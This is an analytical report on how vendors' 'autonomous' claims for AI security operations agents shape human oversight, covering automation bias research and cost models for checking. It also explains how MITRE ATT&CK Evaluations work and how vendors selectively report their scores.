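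### Who decides and who checks

Oversight can shrink because the buyer employs fewer people to check the product or removes approval gates, or because the remaining staff look less carefully. An executive usually decides on staffing and approval gates, while the analyst on shift decides how carefully to look, perhaps a hundred times a day.

The executive sees the sales presentation, the trial results and the monthly reports, while the analyst sees individual verdicts and the evidence for them. Vendors aim staffing claims at the executive, as when Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, promised lower labor costs. An executive's mistake about staffing also lasts longer, because a company can restore an approval gate in minutes but may need months to rehire a night shift.

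Analysts can therefore end up relying on a product they don't trust. If an executive halves the team but the number of verdicts stays the same, analysts have half as long to check each one. Merlin Gillespie of Cybanetix told Help Net Security that when vendors present AI as a way to cut costs, the firm has seen "risk being shifted and massaged rather than removed".

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Security chiefs said the number of alerts made automation essential. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to help handle logins from places too far apart for one person to have traveled between them in time. Analysts disagreed about automated response. One considered it too risky, while another thought responding late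 was worse than wrongly locking an account. Many interviewees also felt strong commercial pressure to adopt AI, so an executive may cut oversight to keep up with competitors without fully believing any vendor's claims.

### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that the product's verdict is wrong, C the cost of the error, h the chance that the checker catches it, and r the cost of the check. A check is worth making when

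h·p·C > r

Suppose that when an AI SOC agent wrongly closes an alert as harmless, the mistake costs the company $50,000 on average, and that checking a closed alert costs $15, which pays for about 11 minutes of an analyst's time at the salary Dropzone AI uses in its marketing. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Situation | Wrong closures (p) | Chance of catching one (h) | Value of a check | Worth $15? |
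|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer believes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $5 | No |
| True error rate, careful checker | 10 in 10,000 | 1 | $50 | Yes |
| True error rate, deferential checker | 10 in 10,000 | 0.2 | $10 | No |

A buyer who believes the low figure stops checking. Over 10,000 closed alerts, the buyer saves $150,000 on checks but can expect to lose $500,000 to attacks that the checks would have caught. The break-even error rate with a careful checker is 3 in 10,000, so a vendor only has to convince the buyer that its product's error rate is below that, not that the product is perfect.

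A checker who usually defers to the agent's verdict finds only two of the ten errors in 10,000 closures. If the executive assumes that the checks catch everything, they will take this low count as proof that the product is as accurate as the vendor claims, and under the rule they will stop checking. To avoid this mistake, the buyer also has to measure h, the share of wrong verdicts its analysts catch, for example by planting some and counting how many they find.

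A hurried check is also cheaper, which complicates the decision. If a three-minute check costs $4 and catches one error in five, its $10 benefit still exceeds its cost. But the company gains only $6 from it, compared with $35 from a careful check. A buyer should therefore compare different kinds of check, not just ask whether the current one pays for itself.

The chance that a closed alert hides an attack depends on how common attacks are and how often the agent misses them. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues describe, about one alert in 10,000 belonged to a true attack. Even an agent that missed every attack there would be wrong on only about one closure in 10,000, so checking every closure would cost more than it saved at these prices. Checking closures on the payroll server would be worth the cost if a missed attack there cost $500,000. This is calibrated oversight, in which the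 amount of human checking matches the product's real error rate and the cost of its errors.

The share of attacks that an agent misses varies widely with its design. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language-model systems had to retrieve the evidence needed to judge each alert. A new design cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4 to 3.1 percent with the same model, alerts and access to evidence. It required the system to commit to an explicit explanation, review that explanation in a separate context, and have stronger evidence before closing an alert. If 25 of every 10,000 alerts were attacks, the original system would wrongly close about ten of them and the new one fewer than one. A vendor could call both systems "autonomous triage", even though checks would be worth about $50 each with the first and $4 with the second. The paper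 presents even the better system as support for analysts and recommends human review of high-impact decisions.

The same rule works for approval gates if r includes the cost of waiting. A high error rate alone is not a reason to require approval. In the earlier example of 10,000 account alerts, the product proposed to lock 101 accounts, and only one belonged to an attacker. Suppose each wrongful lockout costs $100 in lost work. Having an analyst review each proposed lockout then prevents an average of $99 in harm and costs $15 in analyst time. But if the attacker does $20,000 more damage while waiting for the analyst, the delay adds about $198 to the average cost of a review. On these numbers, the company should let the product lock accounts at once, even though 99 percent of the lockouts would be wrong.

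### Misuse, disuse and calibration

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines misuse as relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. A company misuses a weak AI SOC agent if it stops checking the agent's work. Disuse is rejecting automation that could help, as when a company ignores a good agent's verdicts.

Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate part of a job without due regard for how people will do the rest. The operator is left with whatever the machine cannot do, and may respond with misuse or disuse. An executive who buys an agent, dismisses half the analysts and tells the rest to "review exceptions" could cause both.

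*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. The paper defines trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, as overtrust when it exceeds that ability, and as distrust when it falls short. In one example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. At the other extreme, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

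According to Lee and See, trust should change noticeably when the automation's ability changes, and it should differ between functions, so a single overall level of trust is not enough. An analyst might rightly trust an agent to look up an address, but not to decide whether an odd login is an attack. The label "autonomous" makes this distinction harder to draw because it covers both tasks. A 2024 review, *Humans and Automation: Augmenting Security Operation Centers*, similarly recommends more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, and human oversight for ambiguous ones.

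Lee and See add that people's reliance on automation depends on workload and available time as well as trust. Training analysts to be skeptical will therefore achieve little if they have thirty seconds for each verdict.

### What names do to drivers

The best experiments on such labels involve cars, because researchers can change what they tell drivers about a system without changing the system. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports a survey of more than 2,000 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. Each driver answered questions about two of five system names, chosen at random and given without a brand or description. All five systems required an attentive driver. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared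 with 33 percent or less for each of "Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist".

The survey measured beliefs, not behavior, and many drivers had probably already heard of Tesla's Autopilot. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) avoided both problems by inventing two system names and having people drive. They randomly split 90 drivers who had never used such a system into two equal groups. One group learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its abilities and the driver's convenience, while the other learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and gave the same safety information. Everyone then drove the same Cadillac, with its logos covered, for about 31 miles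 on a highway.

| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, whole drive (sampled) | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, whole drive (sampled) | 54% | 70% |
| Drivers who knew afterward that the system does not react to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Drivers who took over 5 seconds to retake control | 6% | 23% |

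All but two of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road. The materials changed what drivers thought the car could handle, and with it their behavior, but not their knowledge of the rule. If analysts respond the same way, a SOC's staff may all be able to recite the review policy and still not check carefully.

The difference in takeover times is weaker evidence than the other differences. The fact sheet from the study's sponsor, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, lists it as a finding, but Singer and Jenness found no statistically significant effect when they compared responses shorter and longer than four seconds. The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest delays. The experiment therefore shows that drivers relaxed more, but it doesn't show that the name made them less able to take over.

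After the drive, 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was. Singer and Jenness suggest that a name may influence people even when they recognize it as misleading. That is possible, but they compared whole groups, so most of the overconfidence could have come from the other 58 percent. They also changed the name and the emphasis of the materials together, so their results don't show how much the name alone contributed.

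Driving the car did not correct the drivers' beliefs. In the DriveAssist group, the share who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27 percent before the drive to 62 percent after it. The route was easy, and the car rarely failed in a way that contradicted what they believed. Singer and Jenness contrast this with an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people used adaptive cruise control on three trips over six weeks. Those who had read an overstated description began with high trust but ended with the lowest trust of any group. A buyer whose security agent wrongly closes an alert as harmless is more like the drivers on the easy highway, because nothing visible happens at the time of the mistake.

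Names are one influence on drivers, and perhaps not the largest. In a later IIHS survey of 600 regular users, reported by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, 53 percent of Super Cruise owners were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for ProPILOT Assist. If the name alone determined owners' comfort, Autopilot should have come first. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may have influenced its owners more than its name did. IIHS also noted in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* that the three groups differed in age and sex.

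Research on AI advice is consistent with the car studies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified objects in a national security scenario with help from a person or an AI. Their decisions depended partly on whether the researchers had described the helper as highly competent or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. The effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a vendor's claim, but the participants were members of the public.

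The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. An approval screen that takes one click to accept but requires a written justification to reject would therefore probably encourage people to accept, whatever the vendor calls the product.

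### From drivers to analysts

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a vendor's autonomy claim reduces human checking in a SOC. Mayoral-Vilches warns that companies misled by the word "autonomous" may cut oversight just when they need it most, but he reasons from robotics and offers no measurements. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, says that users' misunderstanding of a system's abilities contributes significantly to harm and that vendors should communicate clearly. This makes the warning plausible for security products but doesn't show how often buyers cut oversight for this reason.

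The evidence from drivers is better support for the direction of the effect than for its size. Drivers and analysts both supervise a machine that is usually right, and both can become less attentive before anything goes wrong. But a driver watches one road continuously and may die if the car makes a mistake, while an analyst judges hundreds of separate cases and can go back to the records later. The drivers in Singer and Jenness's study had known their system for less than an hour. SOC analysts may use an agent for months and hear about its mistakes from colleagues, so they have more chances to correct a false first impression.

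The biggest difference is that drivers in these experiments both received the description and supervised the car, whereas in a SOC the executive hears most of the marketing and the analyst does most of the supervising. An analyst may never have read the advertisement that led to a smaller team. The driving studies cannot show how a label affects someone drawing up a budget.

Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment on executives by giving security chiefs identical test results for one product, calling it "autonomous" for half of them and "assisted" for the other half, and asking how many reviewers each would employ. In a matching experiment with analysts, they could vary the product's description, plant the same errors for everyone and count how many each group caught. Thurner and colleagues propose related work in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure,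 with and without AI. They would vary the model's reasoning, sources and confidence signals to see which encourage people to rely on it too much.

### Deference among security analysts

Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners to rate five risks of language models, and excessive reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. A few admitted that they did not always verify the AI's output. They blamed inexperience, habit, fatigue, time pressure and the model's coherent explanations for wrong answers. One SOC manager expected that after a tool had worked well for a while, people would "skip the review, because it's easier" and soon do so routinely.

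Thurner and colleagues recorded the manager's comment as a prediction, not an experience. They had also added "excessive reliance" to the list themselves, which may have made it seem more important. But when a researcher asks, people probably understate how often they skip checks. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners recognize the problem, but not of how common it is.

Some practitioners added that only experts can reliably spot errors in an AI's output, while others saw the AI as most useful to junior staff. A company that responds to an autonomy claim by replacing senior analysts with juniors would therefore reduce h, even though its organization chart would still show a person reviewing every verdict.

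In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) watched people triage alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI that was sometimes wrong. One group accepted more of its recommendations and decided faster as the session went on. Another became skeptical after early errors and kept checking by hand even when the AI's later answers were correct. Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively than cautiously, and some mentioned the system's tone when explaining why. A vendor can therefore influence oversight long after the sale through the wording on the analyst's screen.

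This study has serious gaps. Malamas and Koutras do not give the number of participants, and not all of them were SOC analysts. They write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they attribute the difference between the groups to some people seeing errors earlier than others. The skeptics may simply have been more cautious. The researchers also deliberately avoided describing the AI as reliable or unreliable, so they did not test the effect of a vendor's claim.

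Analysts' deference to AI was more mixed on real tickets. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts reused the AI assistant's text on most of 108 tickets but kept its verdict on only 67 percent and its recommendation on 69 percent. They often accepted its evidence but reached their own conclusions. For instance, of the 40 alerts the assistant was uncertain about, analysts closed 26 as harmless, in many cases because they knew that students on the network often ran the software involved.

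These corrections mostly made the alerts less alarming. In all seven outright disagreements, the assistant labelled the alert malicious and the analyst labelled it harmless. No analyst changed a harmless verdict to a malicious one. The assistant may have been right about all 38 alerts it labelled harmless, or the analysts may have checked those alerts less carefully. The study doesn't show which, because nobody independent checked the answers. In Bono's trial of the Microsoft phishing agent, analysts also tended to agree with "harmless" verdicts. Wrongly closed alerts are the most expensive errors in the example above, and human review may well catch them least often.

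The analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study were also well placed to oversee the assistant. The SOC's managers had chosen experienced analysts to improve the chance of catching mistakes, and three of these analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The analysts used the assistant by choice and remained responsible for every report. An understaffed team that has to use a product advertised as autonomous might well defer to it more.

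AI can also make analysts too alarmed. Gillespie described teams that "become unsettled by an AI-generated conclusion" even though the underlying data suggested something harmless. Deferring to the AI in these cases leads to unnecessary investigations rather than missed attacks, so a SOC that counts only missed attacks will not notice the problem.

Less checking can reflect well-placed trust rather than automation bias. In trials of CyberAlly, an AI assistant for SOCs, Mohsin and colleagues found that analysts at first verified everything by hand and later stepped in only when necessary, as the assistant proved accurate. If its error rate really was low, their trust was well calibrated. With a less accurate product, the same change in behavior would be misuse, so a buyer can't tell from the amount of checking alone whether its analysts have become complacent.

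Analysts may also dislike the middle levels of autonomy at which most companies now operate. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred to handle a task entirely themselves or automate it fully, with little interest in sharing it. An approval gate is a shared task, and analysts who dislike that role may approve whatever the product proposes, though a survey of preferences cannot show that they do.

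Controlled evidence from working analysts is still scarce. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), for example, proposes better ways to show analysts how confident an AI is, but tests them only in simulation. The researchers designed a trial with 40 people, 15 of them practitioners, but postponed it because of limited resources and ethics-review constraints.

### Buyers who discount the claims

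Many buyers do not take autonomy claims at face value. In Prophet Security's survey, 57 percent of teams still review every verdict. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted an assistant rather than an autonomous system, and described keeping a human in the loop as normal practice. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the word "autonomous" by itself persuades companies to stop checking.

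The buyers' caution has some basis in research. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed AI alert screening and concluded that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work.

However, a policy of reviewing everything does not guarantee much oversight. The survey figure shows how many teams require a review, but not how long reviewers spend or how many errors they catch. A team with h = 0.2 would give the same answer as a team with h = 1. Autonomy claims could therefore weaken the checking without changing the formal policy, particularly if the buyer has already cut staff.

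Distrust also costs money. Suppose the agent in the example wrongly closes only one alert in 10,000, but the buyer has heard so many inflated claims that it assumes ten. It will pay $15 for each check worth $5, and waste $100,000 over 10,000 closures. Overtrust is more expensive in this example, since a buyer who skips checks worth $50 loses a net $35 each time, or $350,000 in all. But the unnecessary checks use up nearly 1,900 hours that analysts could have spent on alerts nobody has opened.

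Exaggeration by one vendor can make buyers distrust others. In Beggiato and Krems's study, people who had read an overstated description of the cruise control ended up trusting it less than those who had read an accurate or understated one. A company that has bought a product wrongly described as autonomous may likewise dismiss the next vendor's accurate test results. Honest vendors then lose sales, as in the market for lemons, and the company's analysts keep doing work that software could do safely.

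Buyers can test a vendor's autonomy claim before they reduce oversight. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes that companies give AI more freedom in stages as evidence accumulates. A system would first work on historical data, then run alongside analysts without affecting operations, and only then enter limited use. Sensitive searches would still need human approval. This design ties oversight to measured performance instead of the vendor's description, but the paper has no results from companies that use it.

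Making checks easier also helps, because it lowers r and gives skeptical analysts a reason to use the product. Before Banstola and colleagues added screenshots to their assistant's reports, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in more than four weeks, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Over the next nine weeks, analysts used it on 105. Other things changed during that time, including which analysts had access, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

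## What MITRE ATT&amp;CK Evaluations measure and how vendors report them

Few companies can test every product they are considering against a realistic attack, so many rely on outside tests. The best-known tests of endpoint detection and response (EDR) products are the ATT&CK Evaluations, which MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, began in 2018. Vendors quote the results in their marketing, sometimes as proof that a product is autonomous.

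### A catalog of attackers' methods

ATT&CK is a public catalog of methods that real attackers have used. MITRE introduced it in 2015, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), and it soon became the industry's standard vocabulary. Tactics are an attacker's aims, such as stealing login details. Techniques are ways to achieve those aims, such as copying passwords out of a computer's memory, and many have more specific sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in the part of the catalog that covers company networks, as of October 2025.

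A product that raised an alert for every technique in the catalog would be unusable. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives the example of opening a Unix shell, a window for typing commands. Ordinary users do this as well as attackers.

A vendor's claim to "cover" a technique is also vague, because attackers can carry out the same technique in very different ways. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares results from several rounds. Every product in the 2020 round recorded the attacker packing collected data into an archive, but only one of 30 did in the 2022 round.

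### How an evaluation works

The *Methodology Overview* from MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE subsidiary that ran the program at the time, divides an evaluation into design, execution and release. MITRE first chooses a threat, usually a known criminal or state-backed group. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, one team reconstructs the group's methods from public reports, another builds tools that imitate them, and a third works out what a defender should be able to detect.

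MITRE then attacks a mock company network, carrying out the steps in a realistic order. One attack in the 2022 round began with an emailed Word document. Hidden code in the document downloaded a malicious file, which connected to the attacker's server and later fetched a second file to search Outlook for passwords. The order matters because some of these actions look harmless on their own.

Vendors take part voluntarily and, as MITRE (2023) notes, pay for the evaluations. They set up their products in the test network and know in advance which attacker MITRE will imitate. CrowdStrike's *It’s Time to Do Better as an Industry with MITRE Evaluations* calls this an "open-book" test and says vendors get months of notice.

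During the detection tests, the attack runs without interruption. MITRE calls the attacker's individual actions substeps and records how much the product showed about each. These are the categories from the 2022 round, applied to an attacker who runs a password-stealing tool. The three kinds of alert follow an example in Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024).

| Category | What the product shows | In the example |
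|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No record |
| Telemetry | A record, without a judgment | A log entry says that the program ran |
| General | An alert that something malicious happened | The command is suspicious |
| Tactic | An alert with the attacker's aim | Someone is after login details |
| Technique | An alert with the aim and the method | Someone is copying passwords from the memory of a Windows login process |

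"Analytic coverage" is the share of substeps for which a product raises one of the three kinds of alert, and "visibility" also counts substeps for which it records only telemetry. The difference matters for staffing, because telemetry helps only an analyst who already has a reason to search.

MITRE also labels a detection "delayed" if the alert arrived significantly late, and "configuration change" if the vendor altered the product during the evaluation to get the result. According to Forrester, vendors in 2024 had a day after the detection tests to make changes and repeat steps. They could write new detection rules, collect more data or change what the screen displayed.

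In the protection tests, products may intervene, and MITRE records whether they block the attack and how far the attacker gets first. Twenty-two vendors took part in 2022. Shen and colleagues report that 21 stopped the attack that began with the Word document, but only 12 stopped one that copied a computer's disk and its database of Windows settings. On Linux, 9 of 17 products stopped an attack. A failure to block isn't always a fault. Forrester notes that archiving files and sending them elsewhere can be legitimate work, so a good product might allow it.

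Finally, MITRE processes the results, takes feedback and publishes every participant's data. MITRE Engenuity stresses that it doesn't rank products or name a "winner", and that buyers should weigh other factors too. This is reasonable, since a hospital and a bank may need different things from a product, but it also leaves each vendor free to choose which number to headline.

### One result, several honest headlines

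Imagine an attack with 100 individual steps, or substeps in MITRE's terms. A product raises specific alerts for 80 of them and records another 15 only as telemetry. It misses the remaining 5 at first, but sees them after the vendor changes a setting and repeats the test. The vendor can truthfully choose any of these headlines:

| Headline | What it counts |
|---|---|
| "100% visibility" | Everything the product saw, including after the change |
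| "95% visibility" | Everything it saw with its original settings |
| "80% analytic coverage" | Only alerts, with its original settings |

The 80 percent figure is closest to what an analyst would experience. The 15 telemetry records are still useful, because an analyst who follows up on one of the alerts may find them. The last 5 steps mostly show that the vendor's engineers can fix a gap once they know about it, but a customer would not get a second try at detecting the same attack.

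A customer who hasn't spent months preparing for this particular attacker may get fewer alerts than the product raised in the evaluation. But a single early alert can be enough to stop the attack if someone acts on it, so a product with 80 percent coverage doesn't necessarily miss one attack in five.

The vendor can also report results by step, since MITRE groups substeps into larger steps. If the 100 substeps form 20 steps of five, a product that detects one substep in each step can claim "100% of steps" after detecting only 20 percent of the substeps. The total can also exclude tests that a product skipped. eSecurity Planet's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations 2023* (2023) scored most products out of 143, but those that skipped the Linux tests out of 132. A product that detected all 132 would score 100 percent, but only 92 percent if scored out of 143.

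Palo Alto Networks says MITRE dropped the telemetry category in 2024 to prioritize detections that analysts can act on. Without that category, the invented product could claim 80 percent, or 85 percent if the last five steps also raised alerts after the change.

### Rival claims of 100 percent

CrowdStrike claimed 100 percent detection across all 20 steps of the 2020 round. Shen and colleagues found that those steps contained 174 substeps, and that CrowdStrike's product detected 152 of them (87 percent) and raised alarms for 64 (37 percent).

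SentinelOne used the same phrase, "100% detection", for a much stronger result in 2022. The 100 percent refers to the 19 larger steps, but SentinelOne's *Our Take* also reports alerts for 108 of the 109 substeps, none of them delayed, and blocking in all nine protection tests. In the same round, Trend Micro reported alerts for 100 substeps, visibility into 105 and "100% prevention". Vendors can thus claim "100% detection" for products that raise alerts for about a third of an attack as well as for products that do so for nearly all of it.

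Several vendors claimed perfect results in the 2023 round, which imitated the Russia-based group Turla. Palo Alto Networks' *ONLY Cortex Delivers 100% Protection and Detection in MITRE Engenuity* (2023) said Cortex alone had blocked everything and raised an alert for every substep, without delays or configuration changes. It complained that "every vendor is claiming 100% of everything". CrowdStrike advertised detection of all 143 substeps, and Microsoft also claimed full coverage. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) explains that CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted some substeps as detected when their products had only recorded telemetry, although CrowdStrike's caption mentions "high-quality analytics". Techzine puts the average detection score at 73 percent in 2023 and 75 percent the year before.

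CrowdStrike criticized the test in the same post that advertised its perfect score. It objected that MITRE used a lab without background noise and let vendors tune their products in advance and change settings during the test. Because CrowdStrike did well under these rules, its criticism is hard to dismiss as an excuse.

Forrester says a vendor that claims 100 percent is probably showing only the favorable parts of its results, using settings unrealistic for a real company, or treating a learning exercise as a competition. Its earlier post, *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, argues that detecting an attack based on a known group should be "the floor" for a security product, "not the ceiling". The criticism about showing only favorable results fits CrowdStrike's 2020 claim better than SentinelOne's 2022 claim, which included the less flattering number. Forrester also sells reports that interpret the evaluations,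 so it benefits from buyers' confusion, but buyers can confirm its main point from MITRE's published data.

### Connecting the steps

Shen and colleagues analyzed about 16,400 published detections from the first four rounds. They argue that counting substeps gives them all equal weight, even though some connect the other parts of the attack. To show this, they drew each attack in the 2022 round as a graph in which two steps are connected if the first starts the program that carries out the second or writes a file that the second reads.

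In the attack with the Word document, one crucial step was a Windows program loading the downloaded malicious file. A product that missed this step would have trouble connecting the attacker's later actions to the email, whereas missing the step in which Word loaded a different file would not break any connection. Two products that each detect 108 of 109 substeps could therefore differ a lot in how well they explain an attack.

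The attack involved six computers, so a complete record should form six connected groups of steps, or five for a product that didn't support Linux. Of the 30 products, 25 produced the right number. Rapid7's record broke into 13 pieces, Cylance's into 11 and Cisco's into 10, so an analyst would have to work out how the pieces fit together.

Products that detected the connections did not always act on them promptly. In the Word attack, 19 of 22 products had blocked the attacker by the time the document downloaded and ran a malicious file, the point at which Shen and colleagues considered the intent obvious. In another attack, the intruder logged in with stolen credentials, then downloaded and ran a malicious program. Only about half of the products blocked the attack at that point, and most of the others blocked it only when the intruder was collecting information about the system. The final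 scores for the two attacks are the same, with 21 of 22 products blocking each one, although intruders got further in the second.

Blocking earlier is not always better, because an aggressive product may also stop legitimate work. MITRE did not yet publish false alarms in these rounds, so there was no way to tell from the data how often that happened. Shen and colleagues call the number of false alarms an important indicator of how many people a company needs to run a product.

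### Alert volume and false alarms

Before 2024, a vendor could improve its score by making its product extremely sensitive, without the results showing the extra false alarms. MITRE began to address this in 2024 by adding normal business activity as background noise, counting the alerts each product raised, and checking whether products mistook harmless activity for an attack. Palo Alto Networks, which took part, says there were 20 of these false-alarm checks in the detection tests and 30 in the protection tests.

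Forrester reports that one product raised more than a million alerts in three scenarios. Some products raised fewer than 10 alerts rated high or critical, while one raised more than 5,000. An analyst working at the rate Dropzone AI assumes in its marketing, 4,000 investigations a year, would need 15 months to investigate 5,000 alerts. The real work would be less because many of the alerts belonged to the same attack, but most vendors had not grouped their alerts by attack, so someone would first have to work out which ones belonged together.

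Vendors also used the new measurements in their marketing. SentinelOne (2024) advertised "88% Less Noise", meaning its product raised 88 percent fewer alerts than the median participant. That is a real advantage over its rivals, but a buyer can't tell from the percentage how much work remains. The product would have raised 120 alerts if the median were 1,000, and 12,000 if it were 100,000.

Some vendors adapted to the new test in ways that would not help a customer. According to Techzine, they chose settings to match MITRE's criteria, and some turned all kinds of noise into alerts, which would overwhelm a real SOC. One missed detection could count against a product twice, because later scores depended on earlier ones. Techzine says Forrester considered that year's high scores unreliable. About two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps, and results varied much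 more than in earlier years.

### The 2025 round

In its next round, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks people into giving it access and then moves quickly through cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group that tries to stay hidden for a long time. The round was the first to include an attack inside cloud infrastructure and to test whether products could detect reconnaissance, the early stage in which attackers gather information about a target. It also gave more weight to blocking attacks and to alerts with enough context for a SOC to act on.

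Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a test network that was larger and more realistic than before and included devices without the vendor's software, such as an employee's own laptop. These devices exposed a blind spot in many products. MITRE planned seven protection tests but dropped one because the attacker's changes to the login system were too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. An AI product that acts alone would face the same difficulty in a customer's network, where no test designer can remove the ambiguous cases.

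Another protection test contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos wrongly blocked some of it. Yet Cybereason advertised "100% Detection, Visibility, Accuracy and SOC Efficiency". The detection figure can be true, but "100% accuracy" is hard to reconcile with blocking harmless activity unless it refers only to the detection tests. CrowdStrike claims full detection, full protection and no false positives in SecuritySenses' *CrowdStrike Leads the Way in the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*, which fits its absence from Forrester's list of products that blocked harmless activity.

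Sophos advertised actionable alerts for 100 percent of substeps. Forrester found that Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds of alerts, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET grouped related events and generated only a handful per scenario. Some of the hundreds of alerts may not have appeared on an analyst's main screen, but two products with 100 percent detection could still require very different amounts of human work.

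Vendors also entered different combinations of products. Trend Micro used its endpoint, network and cloud security modules together, and Cyberani used several tools from its managed service. A company that buys only Trend Micro's endpoint module may not get the results that the combined modules achieved.

*MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (SecurityWeek, 2025) noted that several of the 11 participants boasted of 100 percent detection and coverage. Techzine puts the average at almost 100 percent and takes this as a sign that the test had become too easy to show differences between products. Weaker products had also left the evaluation, and MITRE had changed the test, so the jump in scores from 2024 does not show that the technology improved that much in a year.

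### Why vendors left

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of participants fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. CrowdStrike skipped the 2024 evaluation but returned in 2025. The departures of Microsoft in June 2025 and of SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks that September drew the most attention.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all said they wanted to use their resources elsewhere. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that Microsoft would focus on new products and its Secure Future Initiative, an internal security program. SentinelOne (2025) wanted to put its engineers on "customer-focused initiatives". Palo Alto Networks also mentioned speeding up innovation, but cited its perfect scores from the previous two rounds and listed other independent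 tests it had passed.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that the evaluations do demand a lot of staff and time. He added two reasons the vendors had not given: MITRE tries to make each test harder than the last and may have gone too far, and it had not kept up a forum where vendors helped set the objectives. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, cited the new alert counts and the untested cloud scenarios as further challenges.

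Critics thought the evaluations had become mainly a publicity exercise. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called them "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on "PR wins, not real security improvements". Gofman also suggested that budget pressure on MITRE had given some vendors a chance to step back. CrowdStrike still took part that year and advertised its results. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck said the evaluations distracted vendors from building better products.

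These explanations are compatible. Preparing for the test costs money, and a vendor will spend less on it once the publicity is worth less. But cost alone doesn't explain why three large companies left in the same year after participating for years. MITRE's harder tests and the new alert counts fit the timing better. A vendor that already advertises 100 percent also has little to gain from a harder test. This doesn't show that the three expected to do badly, and their absence isn't equivalent to a failed test. But buyers can't use the 2025 results to compare the three companies' products with CrowdStrike's.

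### Changes for 2026

MITRE has tried to win vendors back. It planned to revive the vendor forum, and in February 2026 it set up an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK program. Meanwhile, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others have joined a new testing program from the British company SE Labs.

MITRE also promised to change how it reports results. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), an event notice from a MITRE research center, advertised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" but didn't define either phrase. A single scoring rule could solve much of the problem in the 100-step example. If MITRE counted only alerts raised with the original settings, the vendor's official score would be 80 percent, and buyers could easily check a claim of 100 percent against it. The second promise might mean that MITRE will end retests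 after configuration changes, or that vendors will have less influence over what it publishes. Either change would make the results a better guide to what customers get.

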